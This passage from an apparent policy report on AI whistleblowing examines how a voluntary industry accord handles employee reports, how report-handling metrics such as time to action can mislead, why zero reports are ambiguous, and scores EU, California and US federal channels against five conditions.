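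The internal team might well catch the switched test and would then tell the board committee, but nothing in the four layers requires the committee to tell anyone outside. The layers also give employees no reporting route. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, including METR's contact, two days after the company's president signed.

The accord could still help whistleblowers indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products. If a company publicly claims to have all four layers but has not put one of them into practice, an employee could report a possible deception to the commission. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to adopt a common rule on protecting staff who talk to auditors.

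### Measures and how they mislead

An authority or a company can easily calculate the following measures, and can make each of them look good without handling reports any better.

| Measure | How it misleads | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Rises with danger, but also with trust or publicity | Staff survey; number of separate reporters |
| Share acknowledged on time | An automatic reply scores 100% | Time until a qualified person reads the report |
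| Share substantiated | Rises if staff report only what they can prove, or if investigators avoid hard cases | Random checks of rejected reports |
| Time to action | Leaves out cases that are still open | Number and age of open cases |
| Retaliation claims | Fall if people sign settlements or are afraid to sue; rise when a better law makes claims worthwhile | Pay, promotion and departures of reporters after a year |
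| Staff awareness | Completed training doesn't prove that anyone remembers it | Whether staff can name an outside recipient |

Time to action is especially easy to misread. Suppose a body receives ten reports, closes eight simple ones in 30 days each, and after a year still has open the two reports about dangerous models. If it averages only the closed cases, its published average will be 30 days.

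The share of reports substantiated is also unreliable when there are few reports. With eight a year, one case moves it by 12.5 percentage points, so a year-to-year change means almost nothing. An AI authority should publish counts instead of percentages until it has a few dozen cases.

A company should also avoid rewarding managers for receiving few complaints, which gives them a reason to discourage people from complaining.

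### Why zero reports can mean safety or fear

If California's first annual count of employees' reports is zero, that won't show whether nothing is wrong or staff are too frightened to report problems. Companies and critics may still each cite it as proof of their own view.

At one imaginary company, ten dangers arise in a year, and fear keeps the chance that anyone reports a given danger down to 5%. The chance of no reports is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At a second company, only one danger arises, with a 50% chance of someone reporting it, so the chance of no reports is also 50%. If the two kinds of company are equally common, learning that a company received no reports raises the chance that it is the more dangerous kind only slightly, from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55%.

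An anonymous survey separates the two much better. It can ask whether people saw something in the past year that they thought worth reporting, and whether they reported it. At the first company, many would say they had seen something and kept quiet. An outside organisation should run the survey to protect respondents.

### A scorecard for December 2026

The table applies the five conditions for a working channel to the EU, California and the US federal government. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a channel has to meet all five conditions to work.

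| Condition | EU | California | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law protects the warning | Partly: it must concern a likely breach of EU law, which may exclude purely internal use of a model | Partly: employees can report any violation, but only risk staff can report a danger that breaks no rule, and only a catastrophic one | Mostly no: existing laws cover securities and certain industries, and no law covers AI |
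| A competent body receives it | Yes: the AI Office has an anonymous tool and technical staff | Partly: the Attorney General has a hotline, but SB 53 funds no specialists | No: no authority has the job |
| That body can check it | Yes on paper: it can demand documents and test models, but has published no results from reports | Partly: the Attorney General can subpoena records but needs to borrow testers | Partly: investigators can compel evidence of crimes or securities fraud, while the model testers have no powers |
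| The reporter is safe | Partly: the employer must justify any disadvantage, but staff in California probably can't rely on this | Partly: the burden of proof favours employees, but the $10,000 penalty is trivial and contractors have no protection | Mostly no: only reports under existing laws, such as those on securities, carry a remedy |
| Someone has the power to act | Yes: the AI Office can order a model off the market, and the Commission can fine | Partly: the Attorney General can sue over violations, but no office has a clear power to stop a dangerous model | No: no federal rule governs dangerous models, and the accord is voluntary |

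The EU's most useful next step is to publish what its AI Office has done with the reports it has received, because the office's powers are new and employees can't yet judge it by results. California should protect reports of any serious danger, whoever makes them, and hire people who can test a model. The US Senate bill S. 1792 would largely meet the first condition and improve the fourth, but Congress would still have to decide who receives the reports.
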